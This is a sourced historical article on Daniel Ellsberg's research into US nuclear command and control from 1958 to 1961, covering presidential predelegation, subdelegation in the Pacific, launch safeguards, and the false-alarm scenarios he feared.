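# Daniel Ellsberg's Research on Nuclear Command and Control, 1958–1961

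## Who could order a nuclear attack in the late 1950s, and what Ellsberg was sent to study

Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) was an American economist and defense analyst, best known for giving the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Earlier, in 1958, he began working for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute in California whose main client was the US Air Force. Over the next three years he studied nuclear command and control, meaning the people, rules, codes and communications a government uses to order or hold back a nuclear attack. He came to believe that far more people could start a nuclear war than the American public supposed, and that little would stop one from starting by mistake. In 1961, as a consultant to the Pentagon, he tried to change the US nuclear war plans.

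### The rule that the president decides

Officially, only the president could order a nuclear attack in the late 1950s. That rule did not exist when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Harry Truman signed no order for that attack; his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, approved it. Truman took control afterwards, according to The President and the Bomb's history of the policy, *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. On August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, the Army's Chief of Staff told the head of the bomb project not to release a third bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President."

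For nearly three years nobody turned that instruction into a general policy. In May 1948 the Secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, asked for a ruling. He wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the armed services, who were responsible for the war plans, might use the bomb on their own initiative, or the president might keep the decision for himself. Royall wanted the question settled so that nobody would lose time over it after a sudden attack.

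The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defense policy, answered that September in NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. Paragraph 13 gives the decision to use atomic weapons to the Chief Executive, "when he considers such decision to be required." Paragraph 12 requires the military to be ready to use them promptly and to plan accordingly. In paragraph 14 the Council advised against deciding in advance whether, when or in what circumstances the country would use them. The Council made no provision for a president who was dead, ill or out of reach, although Royall had raised the case of a sudden attack.

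Truman's White House claimed in 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorize the use of the bomb, but Congress had passed no such law. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the president's sole authority largely to policy tradition, which officials usually defend by citing his constitutional role as Commander-in-Chief. The Pentagon reaffirmed that authority as recently as 2024.

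Civilian custody of the bombs gave the rule its force in the early years. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the weapons, so an officer who wanted to attack without orders in 1950 would first have had to get hold of one. Truman never let the services hold more than nine complete weapons, which went to Guam from 1951. Eisenhower's administration gradually gave up civilian custody, because newer bombs came with the nuclear core sealed inside and the fear of surprise attack made it seem reckless to store them far from the aircraft. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the stockpile stood at more than 18,000 weapons, and the military had about 90 percent of them. By then an officer might have several bombs on his own airfield, with only procedure and his own judgment to keep him from using them without orders.

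Officially, an order for a nuclear attack came from the president. Under a memorandum that Truman approved in September 1952, the president would authorize the Secretary of Defense, who had no veto. The memorandum also made clear that having nuclear weapons did not mean having permission to use them. The order would go from Washington to the theater commanders, who each led American forces across a region, then to bases and ships, and finally to pilots. The theater commander in the Pacific was the Commander in Chief, Pacific (CINCPAC), at this time Admiral Harry D. Felt. His headquarters in Hawaii had to reach dozens of bases across the western Pacific.

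The President and the Bomb defines "sole authority" to mean that all permission to use nuclear weapons must ultimately come from the president, though he may grant some of it in advance. Predelegation is such advance permission, given to named commanders for stated emergencies. A commander who acts within it has presidential authority even if he has not spoken to the president that day. In an unauthorized launch, by contrast, someone with the physical means begins an attack without a valid order or permission. Under this definition, Eisenhower's secret advance instructions to his commanders were consistent with the rule of NSC-30, but they did not fit the popular picture, in which nothing could happen until the president himself sent a code.

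### Always and never

If an enemy believes that one bomb on Washington would leave the American nuclear arsenal without orders, he has a reason to drop that bomb first. To deter attack, the weapons must therefore always fire when properly ordered, whatever has happened to the capital. They must also never fire without a proper order. Meeting both requirements is often called the always/never problem, and it has no clean solution because many of the measures that help with one make the other harder to meet.

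Predelegation lets a theater commander order a nuclear attack if the president is dead or absent and Washington cannot be reached. This was a plausible situation, since Eisenhower had both a heart attack and a stroke in office. But the commander's headquarters can also be destroyed or lose its radio links, which leaves the forces below him with the same problem. By the same reasoning, he should pass his permission on to officers below him, which is called subdelegation. This reasoning has no clear stopping point, because someone at every level may be cut off. Each officer who receives permission is also one more person who may have to judge what a silence means, without being able to tell from the silence alone whether a headquarters has been destroyed or a transmitter has broken.

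Restraints against unauthorized use carry the opposite risk, that a genuine order will not be carried out. Under a two-man rule, no one person can arm or launch a nuclear weapon alone. This protects against a single deranged or mistaken officer, but it can also block a genuine order if one of the two is dead or missing. A Permissive Action Link (PAL), a device introduced in the 1960s, is a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere, so the weapon cannot be used if the code does not get through.

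In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) described an alert he watched at Kadena Air Base on Okinawa in the fall of 1959. The planes were F-100 fighter-bombers, each with one pilot and one 1.1-megaton hydrogen bomb, which had about half the explosive power of all the bombs of the Second World War. Pilots could wait in their quarters or at the base shop because each had a jeep and driver with him at all times. When the klaxons went off, jeeps converged on the strip from all over the base, and ten planes started their engines almost together. The planes were supposed to be off the ground within ten minutes of the alarm. This made it hard for a Soviet strike to destroy them on the ground, but it also left at most ten minutes to discover that an alarm was false.

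Ellsberg told Davies (2017), in *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War*, an interview for the radio program Fresh Air, that some delegation of the president's authority to order a nuclear attack was "almost essential," because otherwise a single bomb on Washington would paralyze retaliation. He objected to how far down the chain of command that authority had gone and how little there was to prevent its misuse.

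### From decision theory to the Pacific

Ellsberg had come to the subject from economics. At Harvard he wrote his undergraduate thesis on how people choose when the outcome is uncertain, and after three years as a Marine officer (1954–57) he returned there as a Junior Fellow. His research led to a 1961 article that made his name among economists. It described what is now called the Ellsberg paradox, in which people tend to prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, in a pattern that no consistent set of probabilities can explain. An officer who has an ambiguous warning and no word from headquarters also faces unknown odds, with nuclear war at stake. In *Extended Biography*, Ellsberg (2006) wrote that he chose to apply his theory to the decision to start all-out nuclear war, and then found that the person deciding might conceivably be one of the president's many subordinates.

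RAND attracted Ellsberg because it led the field in decision theory. He spent the summer of 1958 there as a consultant, reading secret papers for perhaps 70 hours a week, and joined the staff in June 1959. RAND (2023) includes the consultancy when it gives his years there as 1958 to 1970. Air Force money paid most of his salary. RAND worried above all about a Soviet surprise attack. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and they worked on ways to make sure that American bombers and missiles would survive a first attack and strike back. Because of this belief, nearly all the effort went into the "always" half of the problem. In late 1961 Ellsberg learned that the gap did not exist, and he later called the belief a delusion.

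The Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science agency, had organized a task force to examine and improve nuclear command and control in the Pacific for Felt, and RAND lent Ellsberg to it for 1959 and 1960. According to Publishers Weekly's notice of his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, the study concerned how the "execute" message, the order to attack, would travel, and Ellsberg's attention moved to how one could be sure that no subordinate would attack without it. He told Davies that his job was to find out how people at each level would actually react to the various messages they might receive. The war plans showed this only in part, so somebody had to go and ask them.

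By Ellsberg's account, the team visited every command post in the Pacific over those two years, including Kadena, Oahu, Guam, Tokyo, Taiwan and the command ship of the Seventh Fleet. He also visited Kunsan in South Korea, perhaps the American base nearest to communist territory. Felt had given the team license to "talk to anyone, see anything" on nuclear command and control, which was remarkable access for a civilian paid by the Air Force inside a command run by an admiral. At Kadena, the officer in charge let the visitors choose the moment of that day's alert. Ellsberg touched one of the bombs there and found it warm. At Kunsan, the commander first challenged his right to ask about launch decisions, then accepted it and answered.

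The Pacific was also a good place to study forces that Washington overlooked. The fighter-bombers on Okinawa belonged to the theater commander. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and most of the long-range missiles, thought so little of such planes that before 1961 its planners left them out of their calculations for all-out war. Yet more than a thousand of them were within range of Russia and China, on airstrips and carriers around the communist bloc, and one bomb from any of them could devastate a large city.

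### The lost papers and what remains

Ellsberg could not publish any of this at the time. When he joined RAND, he had signed a promise to reveal classified information only as official rules allowed. RAND's security officer read the form to the jury at his trial (Famous Trials, *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*, 1973). Ellsberg broke that promise in 1969, when he began to photocopy the Pentagon Papers, and he copied his nuclear files as well. According to Norris (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age*, the nuclear files had at least as many pages as the 7,000-page Vietnam study. Ellsberg told Democracy Now! that the files, which were not complete war plans, were essentially his own notes, with some passages copied word for word.

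Ellsberg meant to release this second set after his trial, and gave it to his brother Harry to keep. Harry hid it in his compost heap. When FBI agents began looking around there, he moved it to a trash dump and buried it under an old iron stove to mark the spot. In the summer of 1971, Tropical Storm Doria scattered the stove and the dump down the hillside. Harry searched for about two years, once with a backhoe, and found many green garbage bags but not the documents.

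Ellsberg's fullest account is therefore *The Doomsday Machine: Confessions of a Nuclear War Planner*, a book he published in 2017, more than half a century after the events. Mark Wolverton, who reviewed it for Undark, credits Ellsberg's memory, his note-keeping and the later declassification of much of the material, some of it at Ellsberg's request. Graff (2018) was less enthusiastic in *Daniel Ellsberg's Doomsday Machine*, writing that without the papers the reader gets a "travelogue" instead of a new leak. That is a fair description of the evidence for the Pacific chapters, because conversations on airfields leave few documents and Ellsberg is the only witness on record to many of them.

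There is some check on Ellsberg's memory. Thomas Powers, a writer on intelligence and nuclear weapons, met him in March 1986 and listened to him for eight or ten hours. When Powers reviewed the memoir for The New York Review of Books, he found that page after page matched his old notes almost word for word. So Ellsberg did not embellish the stories over the following thirty years, and he was telling them before the government had released many of the relevant records. But 1986 was already a quarter of a century after the Pacific trips, and he could have been repeating earlier mistakes.

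Some of Ellsberg's own papers survive, mostly about the war plans. His website has his May 1961 draft for the Basic National Security Policy (BNSP), the top-level policy paper whose military section he wrote that spring. It includes both the complete text from his files and the censored version that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) declassified in 1983. The University of Massachusetts Amherst acquired the rest of his papers in 2019, about 500 boxes according to *Our Inspiration*, a page on the site of EIPAD, the university's Ellsberg initiative. They include his *Questions on the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan* (1960), a list of queries about the JCS plan for general war. "General war" was the Pentagon's term for all-out war with the Soviet Union, though officials still disputed its exact definition in 1961. The archive also has his handwritten notes, from about 1964, on SIOP-62, the first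 version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the unified plan for nuclear attack.

The government does not appear to have released any report by the task force on the Pacific study, or any paper that Ellsberg wrote for Felt or RAND about what he found there. Readers can therefore test his account only against documents by other people, several of which have been released. The *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb includes a February 1957 draft of Eisenhower's authorization for the use of nuclear weapons and an October 1958 RAND study by Fred Iklé. The Nautilus Institute's *1960 CINCPAC Command History (Vol. I)* (2012) is the official yearly history of Felt's command. *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), by Wainstein and Moriarty, is the Pentagon's formerly classified history of the whole system, and its second part covers 1954 to 1960.

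## How launch authority passed from the president to officers in the Pacific

Ellsberg reported that Eisenhower had given Felt permission to use nuclear weapons when Felt could not reach the president, and that Felt had given similar permission to officers below him. Declassified papers confirm that Eisenhower predelegated authority to his top commanders, although the released copies were sent to commanders outside the Pacific. Ellsberg is the only source for Felt's delegation to his own officers.

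### From Eisenhower to Felt

Ellsberg said that Eisenhower had "as of 1958" secretly authorized the theater commanders to launch nuclear operations in a crisis if the president was physically unavailable or if communications with Washington failed. He said he learned this by questioning commanders in the Pacific. At a news conference in November 1977, he added that he had seen the authorization for CINCPAC in Eisenhower's handwriting, according to *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), a short agency report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

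Before 1958, Eisenhower had already begun to predelegate authority to use nuclear weapons. In February 1956 he asked the National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon he had. Knight-Boyle traces the policy from that meeting. In March Eisenhower adopted a policy paper under which the president would decide what authorization to give in advance, and in April he allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.

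On May 22, 1957, Eisenhower approved a much wider "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" ("expenditure" officially meant use). In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written in September 1958, James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, summarized it for Gordon Gray, the president's national security assistant. It covered the defense of the United States against attack by air or sea, the defense of American forces abroad and in international waters against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc," and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Felt's forces, spread over foreign bases and the open ocean, came mainly under the second category. But the authorization would take effect only after the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them, which took more than two years.

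Eisenhower, who reviewed the drafts himself, caused much of the delay. On June 27, 1958, he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out," though he conceded that a fast response might require "greater delegation." The remark appears in Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, a collection from the National Security Archive, a private institute that gets government records declassified. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would restrict the weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

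In September Gray took Eisenhower an amended draft, as Gray recorded in *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*. Eisenhower had questions, and his officials brought the instructions back to him in December, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Almost a year later, on November 2, 1959, he was still worried about the wording and wrote to Thomas Gates, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, that it must not amount to "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He told Gates to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the rules. He also wanted to approve any supplementary guidance himself.

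The final orders went out in late 1959. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) names three recipients: the commanders in the Atlantic and in Europe, and the head of the Strategic Air Command. Burr adds "among others." If Eisenhower kept to his figure of six or seven recipients, at least three more commanders received orders, and omitting Felt, whose forces faced China, would have been strange. Felt very probably had such an order, but this is an inference from the other commanders' copies, supported by Ellsberg's testimony.

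Ellsberg's date is harder to accept. The authorization was not yet in force in 1958, and Felt should still have been waiting for his order in the fall of 1959, when Ellsberg watched the alert at Kadena. A separate, earlier letter from Eisenhower would explain both the date and the handwriting, but none of the sixteen papers that the National Security Archive listed in 1998 fits that description. The plan in 1958 was for each commander to receive his instructions in a single sealed copy, which an analyst on loan from RAND should never have seen. The agency report may also have described a signed order as a handwritten one. These doubts do not weaken the warning that Ellsberg took to the White House in January 1961, because the instructions had been in force for about a year by then.

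### What the instructions allowed

A commander could use nuclear weapons on his own authority only if there was an attack of a kind the instructions covered and he had no time or no means to get a decision from the president.

Lay quotes a definition of "attack" from the 1958 draft as a hostile assault so large that it posed an "immediate and vital military threat" to the country's security or to major American forces. Officials revised the instructions between January 1959 and May 1960. Burr's examples from them include a submarine launching missiles at the United States, the bombing or strafing of a major American force, and a major assault on an area abroad that such forces occupied. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the attackers also had to show "the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective." Minor incidents did not count. China's 1958 shelling of Quemoy,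 an island held by Taiwan's troops, would not have qualified unless China also attacked major American forces.

The attack could also be conventional. Burr gives the example of a Soviet army overrunning American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, which would have allowed the commander in Europe to use nuclear weapons first. If Felt's order had the same terms, a large conventional assault on American forces in Korea would have given him the same choice.

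Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the permission also lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or someone empowered to act for him. Each commander had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation."

McGeorge Bundy, national security assistant to Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, summarized the rules on one page in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). The version he summarized, which Johnson had approved that March, was essentially the same as Eisenhower's.

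| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea |
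| Nuclear attack on the US, calling for retaliation | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Every effort consistent with preserving the commander's own forces | Nuclear weapons against the hostile forces, but not against the Soviet Union itself |

The rule in the last row matters most for the Pacific. Under it, Felt could have destroyed an attacking fleet but could not have bombed Vladivostok. Bundy did not mention China, where many of the targets lay. The rule may have been looser at first, since the 1958 draft allowed nuclear weapons against "all elements of the attacking forces," including those on Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay warned that with long-range weapons, such strikes could amount to retaliation.

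### From Felt to the officers below him

Ellsberg reported that Felt had "likewise delegated that authority downward in his command, under like conditions." The 1957 authorization did allow subdelegation. Lay quotes a clause extending the authority "where necessary and appropriate" to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The 1958 draft added commanders of joint task forces and of other commands of similar stature. On this wording, the admiral of the Seventh Fleet, a numbered fleet under Felt, could have held the authority, but the commander of a single airfield could not.

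On December 19, 1958, Eisenhower told his officials that he did not want commanders to subdelegate without his specific approval, with the Seventh Army in Europe as the example, according to the National Security Archive. The Seventh Army was a numbered field army, the level that the 1957 clause allowed, so he had apparently decided that even the highest tier of subordinates needed his consent case by case. It is uncertain how the final instructions dealt with this, because parts of them remain classified, including the details of who was allowed to know about them.

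Ellsberg's testimony is the only evidence that Felt passed launch authority to his subordinates. No released document confirms this or shows to whom any delegation was made, how it was worded, or whether Eisenhower approved it. The claim is plausible because commanders could lose contact with Hawaii just as Felt could lose contact with Washington. The 1957 clause allowed Felt to give the authority to his fleet commander, though doing so may have gone against Eisenhower's wishes. Giving it to anyone lower would have violated both the clause and those wishes.

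Ellsberg sometimes claimed more than his evidence supports. According to the 1977 report, he said that officers down to the rank of major had "Presidential authority to order a nuclear attack." His example was a major at Kunsan who felt he could order his planes to take off, but this belief does not show that a superior had given him the authority.

### What a broken radio link did and did not permit

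Ellsberg thought subdelegation was especially dangerous because the radio links were so unreliable. The links from Washington to Hawaii and from Hawaii to the western Pacific each failed about once a day.

The danger depends on how long the failures lasted. Suppose each lasted an hour and the two links failed independently. Each link then works 23 hours in 24, so both work (23/24)² = 91.8 percent of the time. At least one is down for the remaining 8.2 percent, or almost two hours a day, and both are down at once for 1/576 of the time, or about two and a half minutes a day. If the outages lasted ten minutes instead, at least one link would be down 1.4 percent of the time, or about twenty minutes a day.

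It is also an assumption that the two links fail independently. If a magnetic storm always cut both together for an hour, at least one link would be down only 4.2 percent of the time, but the western Pacific would lose contact with Hawaii and Washington simultaneously.

Under the instructions, these outages alone did not authorize anyone to attack. An outage met only the second condition, that the commander could not get a decision from the president; there also had to be an attack. The Joint Chiefs explained the delegation to the head of the Strategic Air Command as an emergency measure because an attack might disrupt communications. It was not meant for ordinary breakdowns, and Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred before retaliating for one.

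The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to use all available means to find out whether an attack had occurred, and to list in advance every possible way of making contact. Once he had established that communications were impossible, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. Complete silence could therefore count as evidence of the attack that had to occur before he could act. Losing one circuit for an hour would not have been enough, because he had to try the others first. But the rule relaxed Eisenhower's demand that a commander know an attack had happened, in the situation where a mistake was most likely. Felt's order may have had the same clause, since he was even farther from Washington.

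The instructions could apply even when every radio worked. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes a February 1957 version that let a commander act if he could not reach the president or judged that there was no time to wait for a decision. The 1959 orders kept the second condition, "the urgency of time and circumstances." Better radios would have reduced the danger from outages, but an officer under heavy attack would still have had to judge whether he had time to wait.

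This text differs from what Ellsberg said he heard. He described authority to act "in a crisis" when communications failed, and did not mention that an attack had to come first. He may have shortened the rule, or the condition may have been lost as the permission passed from Washington to Hawaii and on to the western Pacific, perhaps by word of mouth because the written instructions were so secret. If the condition was lost, the daily outages would have been as dangerous as he feared, because an officer who knew only the short version could have taken a radio failure during a crisis as permission to attack. The released papers do not show which explanation is right.

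### The warning to Bundy and what the presidents did

Paul Nitze, an Assistant Secretary of Defense in the new Kennedy administration, arranged for Ellsberg to brief Bundy alone at the White House in January 1961. Ellsberg described American plans to strike first and to target cities however a war began, as well as the ways a war might start by accident or without the president's order. The last subject caught Bundy's attention, and while discussing it Ellsberg told him that Eisenhower and Felt had each delegated launch authority.

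The State Department's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination* lists a memo that Bundy sent Kennedy on January 30 about policies "which need review." Bundy warned that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative."

Ellsberg's briefing probably came before the memo. Bundy took office on January 20, according to the State Department, and Ellsberg recalled meeting him in January, so the briefing could have followed the memo only if it took place on the last day or two of the month. No dated record of the meeting has turned up. Even if Ellsberg spoke first, he may not have been the source of the warning. Bundy was reviewing policies from the National Security Council's files and could have read about the delegation there. His warning also concerns a commander cut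 off from the president, which applies to Felt as well as to anyone below him.

Kennedy left the instructions unchanged, and they remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Air Force went ahead with a long-range missile test at the height of the tension. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told other officials that predelegation was "not in the US interest." He worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and thought that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended an updated version of the instructions, which Johnson approved.

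That fall predelegation became an issue in the presidential election. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, spoke about it publicly, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. On September 22 Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

President Johnson tightened the orders in October 1968, shortly before he left office. Under the standing orders, codenamed "Furtherance," the death or disappearance of the president during an attack on the United States would have set off a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China. Knight-Boyle recounts that every adviser at the meeting recommended changing the orders. The new version removed much of the automatic response and told commanders to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces only, so a theater commander could no longer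 use nuclear weapons first.

### Disclosure, and the dispute over delegation today

Ellsberg made the arrangement public in 1977. The report in The Press came out more than five years before the historian David Rosenberg's 1983 article, which Burr names as perhaps the earliest published reference. Burr dates the disclosure to the early 1980s. The first documents came out in 1998, and the government released the 1959–60 instructions, with deletions, only in 2001. Ellsberg was therefore right that predelegation existed, though no one could check his public claim for two decades. The documents also support his 1977 statement that Kennedy and Johnson had renewed Eisenhower's authorization, if Kennedy's decision to leave it in place counts as renewal.

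Ellsberg was less sure at the time about later presidents. He had heard that Richard Nixon renewed the authority with some changes, and he did not know what Jimmy Carter had done. He later concluded that every president since had almost certainly kept some form of delegation.

In her September 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle writes that successive administrations cut back predelegation and eventually eliminated it. The last formal case appears to have ended in 1992. Until then, the head of North American air defense could use low-yield nuclear weapons over the United States and Canada, but only under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded American nuclear forces, told her that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits." Better warning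 and communications had also made predelegation less necessary.

Ellsberg's and Knight-Boyle's accounts largely agree up to about 1992. Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst who studied nuclear command, also found that predelegation lasted at least through the late 1980s. For the years since 1992, Knight-Boyle has the better evidence, including an interview with a man who held one of the relevant commands. Ellsberg reasoned that one bomb on Washington could paralyze retaliation, which explains why a president might want to predelegate but does not show that any recent president has. The current rules are secret, and the Pentagon's 2024 reaffirmation of sole authority does not rule out predelegation, because the two are compatible.

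## Safeguards against mistaken and unauthorized launches

Eisenhower's secret instructions dealt only with permission to attack, and did not physically prevent an officer from attacking without it. When Ellsberg toured the Pacific in 1959 and 1960, the bombs he saw had no coded locks, so a pilot in a loaded plane could fly to a target and drop his bomb without orders. The only safeguards against this were training, procedure and a sealed envelope.

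### One pilot and one bomb at Kadena

When Eisenhower left office, nearly 800 of the roughly 1,700 American nuclear weapons ashore in the Pacific were at Kadena, according to the Asia-Pacific Journal article *Six Decades of US-Japanese Government Collusion in Bringing Nuclear Weapons to Japan* (2021). The pilots of the single-seat F-100s that Ellsberg watched at Kadena rehearsed their alert at least once a day.

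A two-man rule works because the second person can refuse to take part or raise the alarm. On the ground, a base can keep two people beside every bomb, and in a large bomber several crewmen have to cooperate. But once the pilot of an F-100 closes the canopy, he alone flies the plane, checks the codes and releases the bomb, and nobody is there to correct him if he misreads or imagines a message.

In the daily drills, pilots started their engines but did not move their planes, as George Perkovich (2018), a nuclear policy specialist, noted in a review of Ellsberg's memoir for The Wire. The reason was the bomb they carried, the Mark 28. It was designed to be carried inside an aircraft, but the F-100 had no room, so it hung underneath. In a crash or fire, its conventional explosive could go off and scatter plutonium. Another review, Knock LA's *A Global Suicide Vest*, quotes Ellsberg's warning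 of "a possible partial or total nuclear explosion". American weapon designers took this kind of danger seriously. A history by William Stevens, a former official of Sandia National Laboratories, describes years of work on the risk that an accident might detonate the sealed bombs of that era. The National Security Archive has obtained the history.

As a precaution against crashes, pilots did not take off with live bombs in training, so a pilot's first such takeoff would come in a real emergency. Ellsberg expected the pilot to treat it as proof that war had begun.

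### How silence was meant to bring the planes home

Under a procedure called positive control, or fail-safe, a commander who received a warning could get his planes off the ground without sending them to attack. The pilots would fly to a rendezvous area and circle, then go home unless they received a genuine "execute" order. If the rule had been to attack unless told to stop, any radio failure during an alert would have led to an attack. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* described positive signals as "essential to avoid war by accident or miscalculation" once the services had spread so many weapons over so many places.

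According to Knock LA's summary of the memoir, the pilot carried an envelope for telling a genuine execute order from a forgery, with four-digit numbers printed on the outside and others on a sheet inside. The order contained eight digits. If the first four matched a number on the outside, he opened the envelope, and if the last four matched a number inside, the order was genuine.

This safeguard kept a Soviet radio operator from sending American planes to war, but it did not protect against a pilot, who had both halves of the code in his cockpit. Ellsberg feared that a pilot convinced that war had started would open the envelope and send a valid execute order to the rest of his group. The other pilots could not have distinguished it from an order sent by headquarters.

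### The major at Kunsan

Ellsberg gave a full version of the Kunsan story in a 2018 interview with The Real News Network. The major who commanded the base had ten F-100s, armed like those at Kadena and carrying a total of 11 megatons. Other bases could launch under positive control, but Kunsan was so close to communist territory that the major's orders forbade even that. He told Ellsberg that he would launch anyway if he thought his planes were in danger, because a commander had to protect his men.

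Ellsberg asked what the pilots would do if the alarm was false and no execute order came. They might be out of radio contact within minutes. The major thought they would come back, then added, "Most of them." He said that if one pilot broke away and went to his target, "they might as well all go."

It was not good enough that "most" of the pilots would turn back. Suppose each of the ten had a 95 percent chance of turning back and decided independently. The chance that all ten would return is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, at least one plane would attack, and if the major was right that the others would follow, all ten would.

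Ellsberg's details changed over the years. In the 1977 report in The Press, the major had twelve planes and the year was 1960. In *Daniel Ellsberg's Nuclear Nightmare*, Hersh (2026) recalled a talk with Ellsberg from about a decade earlier and dated the visit to 1959. Neither difference matters much. The team toured the Pacific in both years, and the figure of ten may come from Kadena, where Ellsberg saw ten planes start their engines. Accounts of the location also differ. Perkovich put the squadron near the Korean demilitarized zone, and Hersh put the base close to the border and "a few moments by air" from Russia. Kunsan is on the west coast, well over a hundred miles south of the zone, which also casts doubt on Ellsberg's remark that it was probably the base closest to communist radar.

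Ellsberg's accounts differ more seriously on what the major was claiming. In 1977 Ellsberg used him as an example of a junior officer with presidential authority. The 2017 memoir includes the exchange about the pilots coming back, with the same "Most of them." In the 2018 interview, Ellsberg said that both men knew the major's orders forbade a launch. In that version, the major had no permission to launch and was saying that he would disobey. If so, the Kunsan conversation is not evidence that Felt's authority had been passed down to majors, but it is evidence that a major could launch without it.

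### From a false alarm to an attack

Ellsberg feared a sequence of events that begins with a mistaken warning. A commander has minutes to decide, and he sends his planes up to save them. His pilots take off with live bombs for the first time. Knock LA's reviewer raises the possibility that one crashes and his bomb explodes, so that the others see a nuclear explosion on their own airfield. At the rendezvous, the atmosphere or the distance prevents radio contact. The pilots are supposed to go home if they receive no order to attack, but each may wonder whether he has missed the order, or whether the people who would have sent it are dead. One of them decides that one of these things has happened and heads for his target, perhaps after opening his envelope, and the others follow.

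This chain doesn't require anyone to be mad or malicious, and several of its steps were real features of the system. False warnings have happened, as in November 1979, when a training tape loaded by mistake into the American warning system simulated a large Soviet attack.

The last steps are much less certain, because they depend on how men would behave in a situation that none of them had faced. Ellsberg's evidence was the major's guess and the opinion of pilots he met, who agreed that on a first real launch they would be "strongly inclined to expect the worst." But the unreliable radios might also have calmed them, because a pilot who lost contact almost every day had good reason to think that silence meant nothing. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper on American weapon safety, reports many accidents and close calls but no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation.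 That record suggests that the yearly risk was not high, but it cannot show how pilots would have acted at the rendezvous.

### Whether anyone could call the bombers back

Ellsberg also claimed that nobody, not even the president, could stop an attack once a genuine execute order had gone out. He told The Real News Network that neither the Pacific forces nor the Strategic Air Command had an authenticated stop order. The official explanation was that the Soviets might learn the stop code and use it to turn an American attack around. Air Force officers told him instead that a president might lose his nerve or accept a Soviet surrender during the hours of flight, and they did not want him to be able to change his mind. Ellsberg and his Pentagon boss called *Dr. Strangelove* a documentary when it came out in 1964, and the bombers in the film could not be recalled either.

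An official study from the missile-gap years seems to contradict Ellsberg. In it, the National Security Council's Planning Board counted the ability to recall bombers as an important advantage over "irrecallable" missiles. The National Security Archive (2019) published the study in a collection on launching at the first warning of attack.

The two accounts are compatible, however. The Board was considering how to respond to a warning, and bombers launched on warning under positive control would return unless they received an execute order. Ellsberg's memoir mentions a "Return message" for planes still circling. His claim concerned the hours after the execute order, when the Board's argument did not depend on recall. He cited conversations with officers but no document, so the claim still rests on his word. If he was right, a civilian in Washington who read that bombers were recallable could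 easily have believed that the president could stop an attack at any point before the bombs fell.

### The ship at Iwakuni

Civilian leaders could hardly control nuclear weapons without knowing where they were. In early 1960, a nuclear control officer told Ellsberg in great secrecy that a Navy landing ship, the USS San Joaquin County, was anchored with nuclear bombs aboard a couple of hundred yards off the beach at Iwakuni, a small Marine air base in Japan. The Japanese government told its people that it did not allow nuclear weapons into the country. Officially, the ship repaired electronics. In an emergency, it would run ashore and open its bow, and amphibious tractors would carry the bombs to the airstrip.

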